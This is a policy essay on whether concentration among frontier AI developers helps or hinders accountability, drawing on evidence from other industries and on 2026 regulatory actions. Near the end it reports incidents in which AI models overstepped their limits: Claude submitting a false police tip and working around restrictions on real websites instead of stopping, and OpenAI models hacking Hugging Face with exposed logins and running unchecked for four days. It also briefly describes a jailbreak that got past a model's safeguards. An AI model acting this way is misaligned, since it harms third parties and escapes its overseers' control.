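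Laboratory results that depend on prices should apply outside the laboratory more reliably than results that depend on the participants' character. If buyers can see the price but not how much care the seller takes, competition can push the price below the cost of being careful, whether the seller is a student or a corporation. How often this happens in frontier AI is unclear, since a developer with large business customers may face buyers who ask hard questions about testing.

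The rarity of some harms is a bigger obstacle to applying these experiments to AI. Undertreated customers learned at once that something had gone wrong, and only 32% of them traded in the next round, compared with 57% of those who had received an adequate version. Customers can't learn this way about a disaster that has never happened, so the experiments, like Tsoy's model of AI providers, apply to everyday harms but hardly at all to catastrophic ones.

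For everyday harms, the finding about liability and competition is fairly robust if someone enforces the liability. In Dulleck and colleagues' experiment, customers with a single liable seller earned 2.12 points a round. Customers who could choose among four sellers without liability earned 1.21, less than they would have earned by not trading. Customers with both liability and a choice of sellers earned 4.56. If the same holds for AI, a concentrated market with enforced liability would protect customers better than a competitive market without it, and concentration would do the most damage by weakening enforcement.

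## What other concentrated industries show

Researchers have compared how much harm hospitals, airlines, banks and car inspectors did under strong and weak competition. Sorting these industries by whether buyers can see the harm and whether they suffer it themselves resolves much of the apparent contradiction between the results.

| Industry | Can buyers see the harm? | Do buyers suffer it? | What stronger competition did |
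|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with fixed prices and published quality data | Partly | Yes | Mostly fewer deaths |
| Hospitals with negotiated prices and unpublished death rates | Hardly | Yes | More deaths |
| Airlines | Only after an accident | Yes | No clear change |
| Banks | Hardly | Insured depositors don't | Disputed |
| Vehicle emissions tests | They see the test result | Only as members of the public | More cars wrongly passed |
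| Carmakers' exhaust emissions | No | Only as members of the public | More cheating |

### Hospitals and airlines

Patients suffer from bad treatment but can rarely judge it in advance. Researchers often measure a hospital's quality by its death rate after heart attacks, because deaths are hard to hide and hospitals have little chance to pick healthier patients in an emergency.

Kessler and McClellan (2000), in *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?*, studied elderly Americans who had heart attacks between 1985 and 1994. Medicare, the public insurance program for the elderly, set the prices for their care. In 1991, patients in the most concentrated hospital markets were about 1.5 percentage points more likely to die within a year than those in the least concentrated. Gowrisankaran and Town (2003), in *Competition, Payers, and Hospital Quality*, found that in southern California, competition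 for privately insured patients was associated with fewer deaths, but competition for Medicare patients was associated with more, possibly because Medicare paid too little to make those patients worth attracting.

England has tried two systems of hospital competition. In the 1990s, health authorities and some family doctors bought hospital care at negotiated prices. They could see waiting times, but the government did not publish death rates. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that hospitals facing more competition shortened their waiting times, but more of their heart attack patients died. In 2006 the government let patients choose their hospital, with fixed prices and more published information about quality. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper and colleagues, 2011) found that death rates then fell faster where competition was stronger. *Death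 by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) estimated that a 10% lower Herfindahl-Hirschman index was associated with about 3% fewer heart attack deaths.

Pollock and other critics objected that people having heart attacks don't choose their hospital, so patient choice can't have saved them. Supporters reply that a hospital which improves its management to attract patients for planned operations will treat emergencies better too. That explanation is plausible, but the link it proposes is indirect. The government also changed prices and information at the same time, so we can't tell from the comparison which mattered more.

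Frontier AI resembles the English hospitals of the 1990s in that developers set or negotiate their prices and that customers see speed and capability much better than safety. The resemblance is weaker for everyday errors, which customers notice much as the English buyers noticed waiting times.

Airline passengers can't inspect an engine either. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the accident rates of 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the previous year. A margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years,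 so it is unlikely to exist simply because some airlines had managers who were good at both profits and safety.

Most of the effect came from smaller airlines, for which the same rise in margin went with 14% to 19% fewer accidents, depending on the version of the analysis. The largest airlines showed no clear effect. Rose suggests that they may have had easier access to money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration held them more closely to its standards. The second explanation would support the view that large firms are easier to supervise, but the data can't show which explanation is right. Accidents were also too rare to prove that small and large airlines differed in this way, since an average airline had 1.3 accidents a year and a fatal one only every six years.

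Rose therefore repeated the analysis with incidents, which are dangerous events short of an accident. Between 1981 and 1986, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines. At the largest airlines, higher margins were associated with slightly more reported incidents. Airline incident reports, like AI incident reports, depend partly on the company's honesty, so a careful company can look worse than a careless one that reports fewer of its incidents.

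Rose measured profit, which is only one way competition might affect safety. Competition grew after the US government let airlines choose their own fares and routes in 1978, but accident risk in these data did not rise. A later study by Madsen found a more complicated relationship between profit and safety. According to a summary published by Brigham Young University, the 133 US airlines it covered from 1990 to 2007 were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% gap between an airline's results and its profit goal was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Managers close to a target may be most tempted to cut spending on safety. If the same holds in AI, the developers most tempted would be those about to miss a launch date or a sales forecast, whatever their profits.

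Airlines have something AI developers lack. Investigators examine every serious crash and usually find the cause, and the pilots are on board.

### Vehicle inspections

The owner of a polluting car sees the result of its emissions test immediately and prefers that the car wrongly pass, because a failure means paying for repairs. Everyone who breathes the exhaust bears the harm of a wrong pass.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations couldn't compete on price, but they could attract customers by being lenient. Owners were 11% less likely to return the next year to a station that had failed their car. Most stations also did repairs, and servicing and repairing a single car could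 cost more than $2,000 a year.

About 93% of cars passed. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by roughly 0.07 percentage points, so about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times that effect, and the pass rate kept rising up to the fifth or sixth rival. If AI developers behaved like this, going from one developer to three would matter more than going from three to eight.

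Bennett and colleagues inferred cheating from where the effect appeared, without observing it directly. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer, but some of the car's self-checks then remain incomplete until someone has driven it for a while. Testers could accept two incomplete checks on cars from 2000 or earlier, but only one on newer cars. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and that of the newer ones by almost nothing. Rivals had no such effect at stations that tested only their own company's vehicles, or on luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation that fits all three patterns.

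Each nearby rival increased leniency about four times as much at new stations as at established ones. But new stations started out stricter, so Bennett and colleagues estimate that a new station became more lenient than an established one only when it had at least five rivals nearby.

The effect is also small compared with total cheating. Earlier studies, mostly of an older tailpipe test that was easier to manipulate, estimated that between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed passed fraudulently. Even a station with no rivals wants to keep its customers happy. In 2010 New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits, including at least one at every station, and revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. But one audit a year is very little when the average station tests about 600 cars. This supports the argument that a few firms are easier to supervise than many.

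One AI counterpart to a lenient inspector is an outside safety tester that developers choose and pay. A strict tester could lose work to a lenient one, so having many testers may produce worse tests unless someone other than the developer chooses the tester. Bennett and colleagues cite similar evidence from finance, where companies pay for the ratings of the bonds they issue. Becker and Milbourn found that these ratings rose after a third rating agency entered the market.

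The other counterpart is a model that helps with requests it should refuse. A user who wants help planning a crime can try several developers' models and choose the most permissive, and more developers means more models to try. The victims have no say in that choice. But few AI users want that kind of help, whereas nearly every owner of a failing car wants a pass, and business customers may prefer a supplier whose model refuses. The commercial pressure to be lenient should therefore be much weaker than in New York, except where strict safeguards also block harmless requests.

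### Banks

A failing bank can damage borrowers, other banks and the public fund that insures deposits. Insured depositors get their money back, so they have little reason to check how their bank is run.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, asked why US deposit insurance had worked well for decades and then run into serious trouble in the early 1980s. Keeley proposed that banking licences had lost value. While competition was weak, a bank could expect years of good profits from its licence, and it would lose them if it failed. As competition increased, banks had less to lose, so they bought riskier assets and held less capital. The 1988 working paper version tested this with data on 85 large bank holding companies (firms that own one or more banks) from 1970 to 1986.

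Valuable licences can restrain banks from taking risks, which resembles the economic theory of reputation, but regulation can restrain them too. Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, followed US banks from 1986 to 2003 and found that valuable licences restrained risk-taking at first but less in later years, even though the licences had become more valuable. They attribute the change to larger capital reserves, closer supervision and investors who had started to charge risky banks more.

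Boyd and De Nicoló argued in 2005 that stronger competition could instead make loans, and therefore banks, safer. They reasoned that a bank with little competition charges more for loans, and that borrowers with expensive loans take bigger risks and default more often.

These theories are hard to test because banks also enter a market when business is good. Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, got around this by using changes in state law. For most of the twentieth century, US states kept out banks from other states, and they lifted these bans at different times in the 1980s and 1990s. When California opened its market to banks from Arizona, banks in southern California faced more new competition than those in the north, because they were closer. Jiang and colleagues used such differences to compare 446 bank holding companies between 1987 and 1995, allowing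 for anything that affected a whole state in a given year. When the competition a bank faced rose from the 25th to the 75th percentile, the volatility of its share price rose by about 50%, and so did its losses on its worst trading days. Its profits fell, it lent more to new customers, and it moved into less traditional business. The study's main weakness is that share price volatility shows how risky investors thought a bank was, not whether it failed.

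Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022) studied how barriers to entry affected bank failures, using a nineteenth-century capital rule. Founding a national bank in a town of more than 6,000 people required twice as much capital as in a smaller town, so a town that just passed the limit at the 1880 census became harder for new banks to enter than one that just missed it. Existing banks didn't have to raise more capital. *Once Upon a Time in the Banking Sector* (2019), the researchers' article in Liberty Street Economics, reports that lending grew about 20 percentage points less over ten years in the towns with the higher barrier. Where entry was easier, the local economy grew faster, but banks took more risk and failed more often in bad times.

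There was no deposit insurance at the time and no central bank to rescue anyone. Depositors stood to lose their savings, but that wasn't enough to keep the banks careful. The risk of harm to buyers seems to do little to make sellers careful if buyers can't foresee it.

*Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Havránek and Žigraiová, 2015) combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little connection between competition and stability. *Another Look at "Bank Competition and Financial Stability"* (Bandaranayake, Das and Reed, 2019) checked this result by collecting 762 more estimates from 35 other studies. Across all 1,360 estimates, the average correlation after allowing for other factors was between -0.009 and -0.001. Even 0.07 would be small by a common standard in economics. These two studies are more convincing than most of the research on the subject, though most of it disagrees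 with them.

An average near zero can mean that competition has no effect, that it makes banks riskier in some places and safer in others, or that it was poorly measured. Many of the combined studies measured competition by market concentration, yet Jiang and colleagues point out that US banking became more concentrated after states let in new competitors. A study that relied on concentration would have shown competition falling when it was rising. Any study of AI that measured competition by the number of developers or by an HHI would have the same problem.

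Competition also seems to have made banks' accounts more honest. *Competition and Bank Opacity* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2016) found that banks facing more competition had fewer suspicious entries for expected loan losses and had to correct their published accounts less often. If this applied to AI, more competition could lead developers to take more risk but disclose it better, which would weaken one part of accountability and strengthen another.

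Frontier developers resemble the banks Keeley studied in that they have large future profits to protect and much of the damage from a serious failure would fall on others. The comparison is poor on supervision, because bank regulators can compare a bank's capital with its risks and step in before it fails, while nobody has an equivalent measure for an AI model.

### Carmakers and exhaust fumes

Drivers can't see how much nitrogen oxide their cars emit, and they breathe only a tiny part of it. Volkswagen fitted millions of diesel cars with software that cut emissions only when it detected an official test. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that compared carmakers using emissions measured outside the laboratory. The researchers measured competition by each carmaker's market share and by the number of similar models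 available to buyers, and found more cheating where competition was fiercer. This is a statistical association, so other differences between carmakers could explain some of it, but it matches the New York result and comes from an industry of very large firms.

Carmakers have also agreed to do less about pollution. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to avoid competing over pollution-control devices. According to the complaint, they shared patents and agreed that none of them would install a device until all were ready. In 1961 they allegedly agreed to wait another year before fitting a simple device for crankcase fumes to cars sold outside California, although they could have done it sooner.

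The companies also told California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices made by outside firms, which meant that new cars would soon have to carry one. The carmakers then found that they could fit their own devices to the 1966 models, a year earlier than they had said was possible. The outside firms brought about this change, after years of requests had failed, by showing that exhaust controls were feasible. Independent AI safety researchers could similarly show that precautions are feasible if they can test their methods on the leading models.

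The companies settled the case in 1969. They admitted nothing and paid no fine, but promised not to conspire and agreed to license the patents covered by their agreement without charge. People harmed by the smog got little from the settlement. In 1973 a federal appeals court ruled that farmers with damaged crops couldn't claim damages under antitrust law, because they weren't part of the market in which the companies had restrained competition.

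The European Commission's 2021 case involved an agreement between BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group that lasted from 2009 to 2014. All three made diesel cars that injected a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to neutralise nitrogen oxides. A bigger tank lets a car use more fluid between refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should go between refills, and assured one another that none of them would clean exhaust better than the law required. All three admitted taking part. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the others. It was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel solely for holding back technical development.

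The three German companies had many competitors in Europe, so an agreement can be worth making even when it covers only part of an industry. Such an agreement is still easier to reach among three companies than among thirty. Granting immunity to the first company to confess makes the agreement harder to maintain, but the Commission's decision came seven years after the conduct had ended.

Volkswagen belonged to this cartel while it was also cheating on emissions tests. Carmakers competed hard on price, power and comfort, which buyers could see, but three of them agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust, which buyers couldn't see. AI developers could make a similar agreement about an unseen precaution, such as testing for dangerous capabilities. The comparison is weakest on timing, because a car model stays on sale for years with the same tank, while AI developers release models every few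 weeks and would have to keep renegotiating any agreement to do less.

### Auditors and the fear of convicting one

A company chooses and pays its own auditor, much as a car owner chooses and pays a vehicle inspector, while investors bear most of the harm if the auditor misses a fraud. There are very few large auditors.

There were five big accounting firms until 2002. In March of that year the Justice Department charged one of them, Arthur Andersen, with obstruction of justice for shredding documents about its client Enron, an energy company that had collapsed after an accounting fraud. A jury convicted the firm in June. A convicted firm couldn't audit companies listed on US stock exchanges, and many clients had already left. Andersen had about 28,000 employees in the United States, nearly all of whom had nothing to do with Enron. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in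 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

Three months after that ruling, KPMG, one of the four survivors, admitted that it had sold fraudulent tax shelters that cost the US government at least $2.5 billion in taxes. The Justice Department charged the firm but agreed to drop the case if it reformed. The attorney general justified the decision by citing the harm that a conviction could do to innocent employees and the economy. KPMG paid $456 million, closed part of its tax business and accepted an outside monitor, and the government dropped the charge in 2007.

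The payment was a substantial penalty, more than three times the $128 million KPMG had earned in fees from the shelters. But prosecutors had given up their strongest threat, and every large auditor could see why. The four largest firms audited 98% of the 1,500 largest US public companies in 2006, according to the Government Accountability Office. A large company often has fewer than four to choose from, because a firm may not audit a client for which it does certain kinds of consulting. Losing another firm might have left some companies with no acceptable auditor.

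Prosecutors may have overestimated the danger that a conviction will destroy a company. Markoff (2013), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, found no publicly traded company that had gone out of business because of a federal conviction between 2001 and 2010. Andersen was unusual because a conviction barred it from its main business and because an auditor depends almost entirely on its reputation. But prosecutors choose whom to charge, and they may have spared the companies most likely to collapse.

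Prosecutors seem to treat large companies differently. In *Too Big to Jail* (2014), Garrett collected 255 agreements made between 2001 and 2012 in which US prosecutors let a company avoid conviction. Large public companies were much more common among the companies that got these agreements than among those convicted, most of which were small. In about two thirds of the cases settled this way, prosecutors charged no individual employees either.

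HSBC, a British bank, signed such an agreement in 2012 and paid $1.9 billion after failing to stop Mexican drug cartels from laundering money through it. Four years later, Republican staff of a congressional committee reported that the Justice Department's leaders had rejected an internal recommendation to prosecute because they feared for the financial system. HSBC had many competitors, so the problem was its size and its connections to the rest of that system. In 2014, Credit Suisse pleaded guilty to helping Americans evade taxes and stayed in business because regulators had agreed in advance to let it keep its licences. Authorities can convict an important company if they first make sure that its customers won't suffer.

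Frontier AI is about as concentrated as auditing, and its customers depend on their suppliers at least as much, but they can leave more easily. Many businesses already pay both Anthropic and OpenAI, whereas a public company has one main auditor and needs months to replace it. It is much less certain that the remaining developers would have enough computing power to take on a large rival's customers at short notice. A regulator also has milder options than Andersen's prosecutors had, such as ordering a developer to withdraw one model or switch off one feature. Customers of a withdrawn model could go back to the developer's previous one, which is often only a few weeks old.

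## What regulators have done so far

The US government has already tried one of those milder options on a frontier developer. Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. By Friday night, the Commerce Department had forced both offline with a letter. This is evidence against the claim that the leading AI companies have become too powerful for regulators to confront.

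### The export-control order of June 2026

Fable and Mythos share an underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend software and networks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive required the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models kept running. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client briefing, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

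The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and repair its flaws, and had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

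Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But by its account, researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

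The order had an unusual legal basis, an "is informed" letter. US export regulations let the Commerce Department use these letters to tell a company privately, and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that they can cover the use of a chatbot. The regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered foreigners from every country.

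The word "export" is also a problem. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable sends questions and receives answers, and never sees the model's parameters or source code. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. In response, the Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. The regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a patient engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

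Rozenshtein is somewhat less critical of the government and finds the legal framework at least plausible. He also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23.

The government then lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, as first reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable became available again the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the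 government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main one. It blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but rejects harmless coding requests more often. If Anthropic is right that the original jailbreak was trivial, the classifier inconveniences users while preventing very little harm.

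### Reach, fairness and dependence

With a single letter, Commerce took away a product that, according to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people had access to. The order worked because the models ran on servers Anthropic controlled. Its success supports the view that large, visible developers are easy to control, but the number of competitors had little to do with it. Sending letters to thirty such developers would not have been a great burden for a government department. Kimi K2.7 could produce the same attack, but Commerce could not have withdrawn it with such a letter because it was an open-weight model.

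The US order also cut off access to the model for people in Europe, whose governments had no part in the decision. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law to set the standard and procedure for doing so. It also warned that if every developer had to withdraw a model because of one narrow jailbreak, releases would nearly stop across the industry.

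The government's earlier dispute with Anthropic makes the order harder to interpret. In February the Pentagon moved to cut the company off as a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models with comparable abilities. The government may have acted out of alarm about cyberattacks, hostility to Anthropic, or both.

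This matters for deterrence as well as for fairness. Suppose a shutdown costs a developer $200 million and a month of extra testing costs $10 million. If testing cuts the chance of a shutdown from 11% to 1%, it saves an expected $20 million and is worth doing. If shutdowns depend mostly on politics, so that testing cuts the chance only from 12% to 10%, it saves an expected $4 million and isn't worth doing. In the second case, the developer is more likely to be shut down but has less reason to be careful. It might do better to spend the money on building good relations with officials.

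In the same month, OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave access only to vetted partners, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). A June 2 executive order had set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. OpenAI said that such reviews weren't sustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

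The government helped Elon Musk's xAI instead. The civil rights organisation NAACP had sued the company under the Clean Air Act over gas turbines that power a data centre in Mississippi, and the Justice Department intervened to end the case. The department had never done this before in a citizens' suit against a private company, as Anderson, Frazier and colleagues (2026) discussed in *Rational Security*. All three companies sell in the same concentrated market, so concentration can't explain why the government treated them differently.

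The government was relying on Anthropic while punishing it. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, was using an earlier version of Mythos while the department argued in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By June, about six Anthropic engineers were working at the agency, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times: NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026).

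This dependence may well have shortened the order, though it didn't prevent it. The first customers to regain access were government agencies and big companies. Rozenshtein adds that officials wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry.

### The laws written for frontier developers

Four newer laws work more slowly and give developers more warning. One of them, California's SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and puts extra duties on "large" developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, from AGORA, a database of AI legislation).

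A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

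On paper, California is stricter with large AI developers than with small ones. The penalty clause, which allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large developers, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but they face no fine under this clause if they don't.

Under California's SB 53, the state can fine a large developer for breaking a safety framework that the developer itself wrote. A violation is much harder to prove if the framework promises only "appropriate" testing than if it promises a specific test before every release. The law also gives the state no power to stop a release.

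New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final version uses the same thresholds as California's law and much of the same language, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe one has happened. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Victims can't sue under the act. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules, so New York will have specialist staff, while California relies on its emergency services office and its attorney general.

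The large developers will pay for that office in proportion to their size, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. This protects the office from budget cuts, and bank supervisors have long been funded in a similar way. But if three companies provide most of the money, the office may be reluctant to do anything that would drive one of them out of the state.

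Developers must also tell New York who owns them. A private company has to list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, while a publicly traded one has to list only those with at least 50%, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The rule for private companies would reveal large investments by cloud companies, which matters if lawmakers want to make wealthy investors share a developer's liability. The rule for public companies would reveal almost nothing, but US securities rules already generally require public disclosure of holdings above 5% in those companies.

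Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. If developers can choose their auditors, they may favour lenient ones, as New York's car owners did when choosing inspection stations.

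The European Union's AI Act has the broadest rules. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models have had to document them, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of models released earlier have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of models that could pose systemic risks must also test for those risks, reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents. The act presumes such risks in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine model developers up to 3% of their worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and the EU's Court of Justice can review its fines. Anthropic wanted a similar written procedure from the US government.

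There is very little enforcement to judge. Two of the four laws aren't in force yet, and the Commission has had the power to fine for only four months. Neither California nor the Commission appears to have fined a frontier developer under these rules. Outsiders can't tell how many incidents have been reported to California, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027.

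The federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI. An executive order of December 11, 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

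### What the fines are worth

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The quarter had 92 days, or 2,208 hours, so the company took in

$17 billion ÷ 2,208 = about $7.7 million an hour

At that rate it needs about eight minutes to take in $1 million. The other penalties compare like this:

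| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic needs to take it in |
|---|---|---|
| New York, each day without an ownership statement | $1,000 | Half a second |
| California, each violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| European Union, 3% of a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate | $2 billion | 11 days |

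Both states had considered larger fines. Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The first version of New York's bill allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Even $30 million is less than four hours of revenue, and any fixed sum soon becomes small for a company whose revenue grew twelvefold in a year.

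The developer in the earlier example could save $10 million by skipping a month of testing. If its published framework promised the test and California treats skipping it as one violation, the developer comes out at least $9 million ahead even if it is certain to be caught. Under the European maximum fine of $2 billion, skipping the test loses money on average once the chance of a full fine exceeds 0.5%.

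A limit based on a share of revenue is also weaker when a company grows this fast, because the European limit uses revenue from the previous financial year. Anthropic took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If every quarter that year had matched it, the 3% limit would be $168 million, or about 22 hours of revenue at the 2026 rate. The chance of a full fine would then have to exceed 6% to make the test worthwhile. A legislature could fix this by using revenue from the most recent four quarters.

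An order to take a model offline costs the developer more than a state fine almost immediately. Fortune's figures imply that Anthropic took in about $127 million a day in the second quarter. Losing only 1% of that while Fable and Mythos were offline would have cost it about $1.27 million a day, more than California's maximum fine. The cost of such an order also rises as the company grows, so legislatures don't have to keep updating the amount.

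But a stop order also hurts customers, whereas a fine falls on the company. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration among businesses that had hoped to use the new models to find and fix vulnerabilities. Regulators will therefore hesitate to use stop orders for paperwork offences or for harms that have already ended. They need a penalty that is larger than a fine worth eight minutes of revenue but less severe than a shutdown, and of these four jurisdictions only the EU clearly has one.

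### Who finds out about a harm

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most of these cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

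The false tip from Anthropic's Claude was marked as spam and seems to have done little damage. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

A police department that receives a false tip online has little chance of tracing it to an AI model, let alone to one that a company was using internally. Only the developer has the records. Having few developers doesn't help much, because even a regulator watching a single company would have to rely on that company's logs and its willingness to read them.

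SB 53 probably wouldn't have required a report of the false murder tip, which doesn't fit the law's definition of a critical safety incident. That definition covers death or bodily injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm on the scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and models that deceive their own developer in ways that greatly increase such risks. Even when an incident qualifies, California's 15-day deadline runs only from when the developer discovers it. A company that takes two months to notice an incident and then reports it within two weeks has met the deadline. New York's 72-hour deadline has the same gap. A developer that monitors its models poorly will have fewer incidents to report because it discovers fewer, much like the airlines whose incident records depended on their own honesty.

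In a more serious case, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and operated unchecked on the internet for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). They used exposed logins to get into at least four services. Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, wants a way to shut such models down, though a kill switch is useful only after somebody has noticed the problem.

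Because so few companies lead the market, a state or federal office could place a few specialists at each of the leading AI developers, as bank supervisors do at the largest banks, and let them read the monitoring records directly. None of the three state laws provides for this, although New York's new office can add reporting requirements.

### Chatbots and consumer protection

Most of the harms that have reached the courts involve ordinary chatbots, and the frontier laws barely cover these harms. A teenager's death after months of conversations with an assistant doesn't meet California's threshold for catastrophic risk, so officials have to rely on older consumer-protection laws, which forbid unfair and deceptive business practices.

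In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, especially for children. They were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The orders were part of an industry study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. Three months later the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, a small company whose AI tool could write fake product reviews, and cited the administration's AI policy. Rytr had no market power, so the FTC's leniency came from a change of policy.

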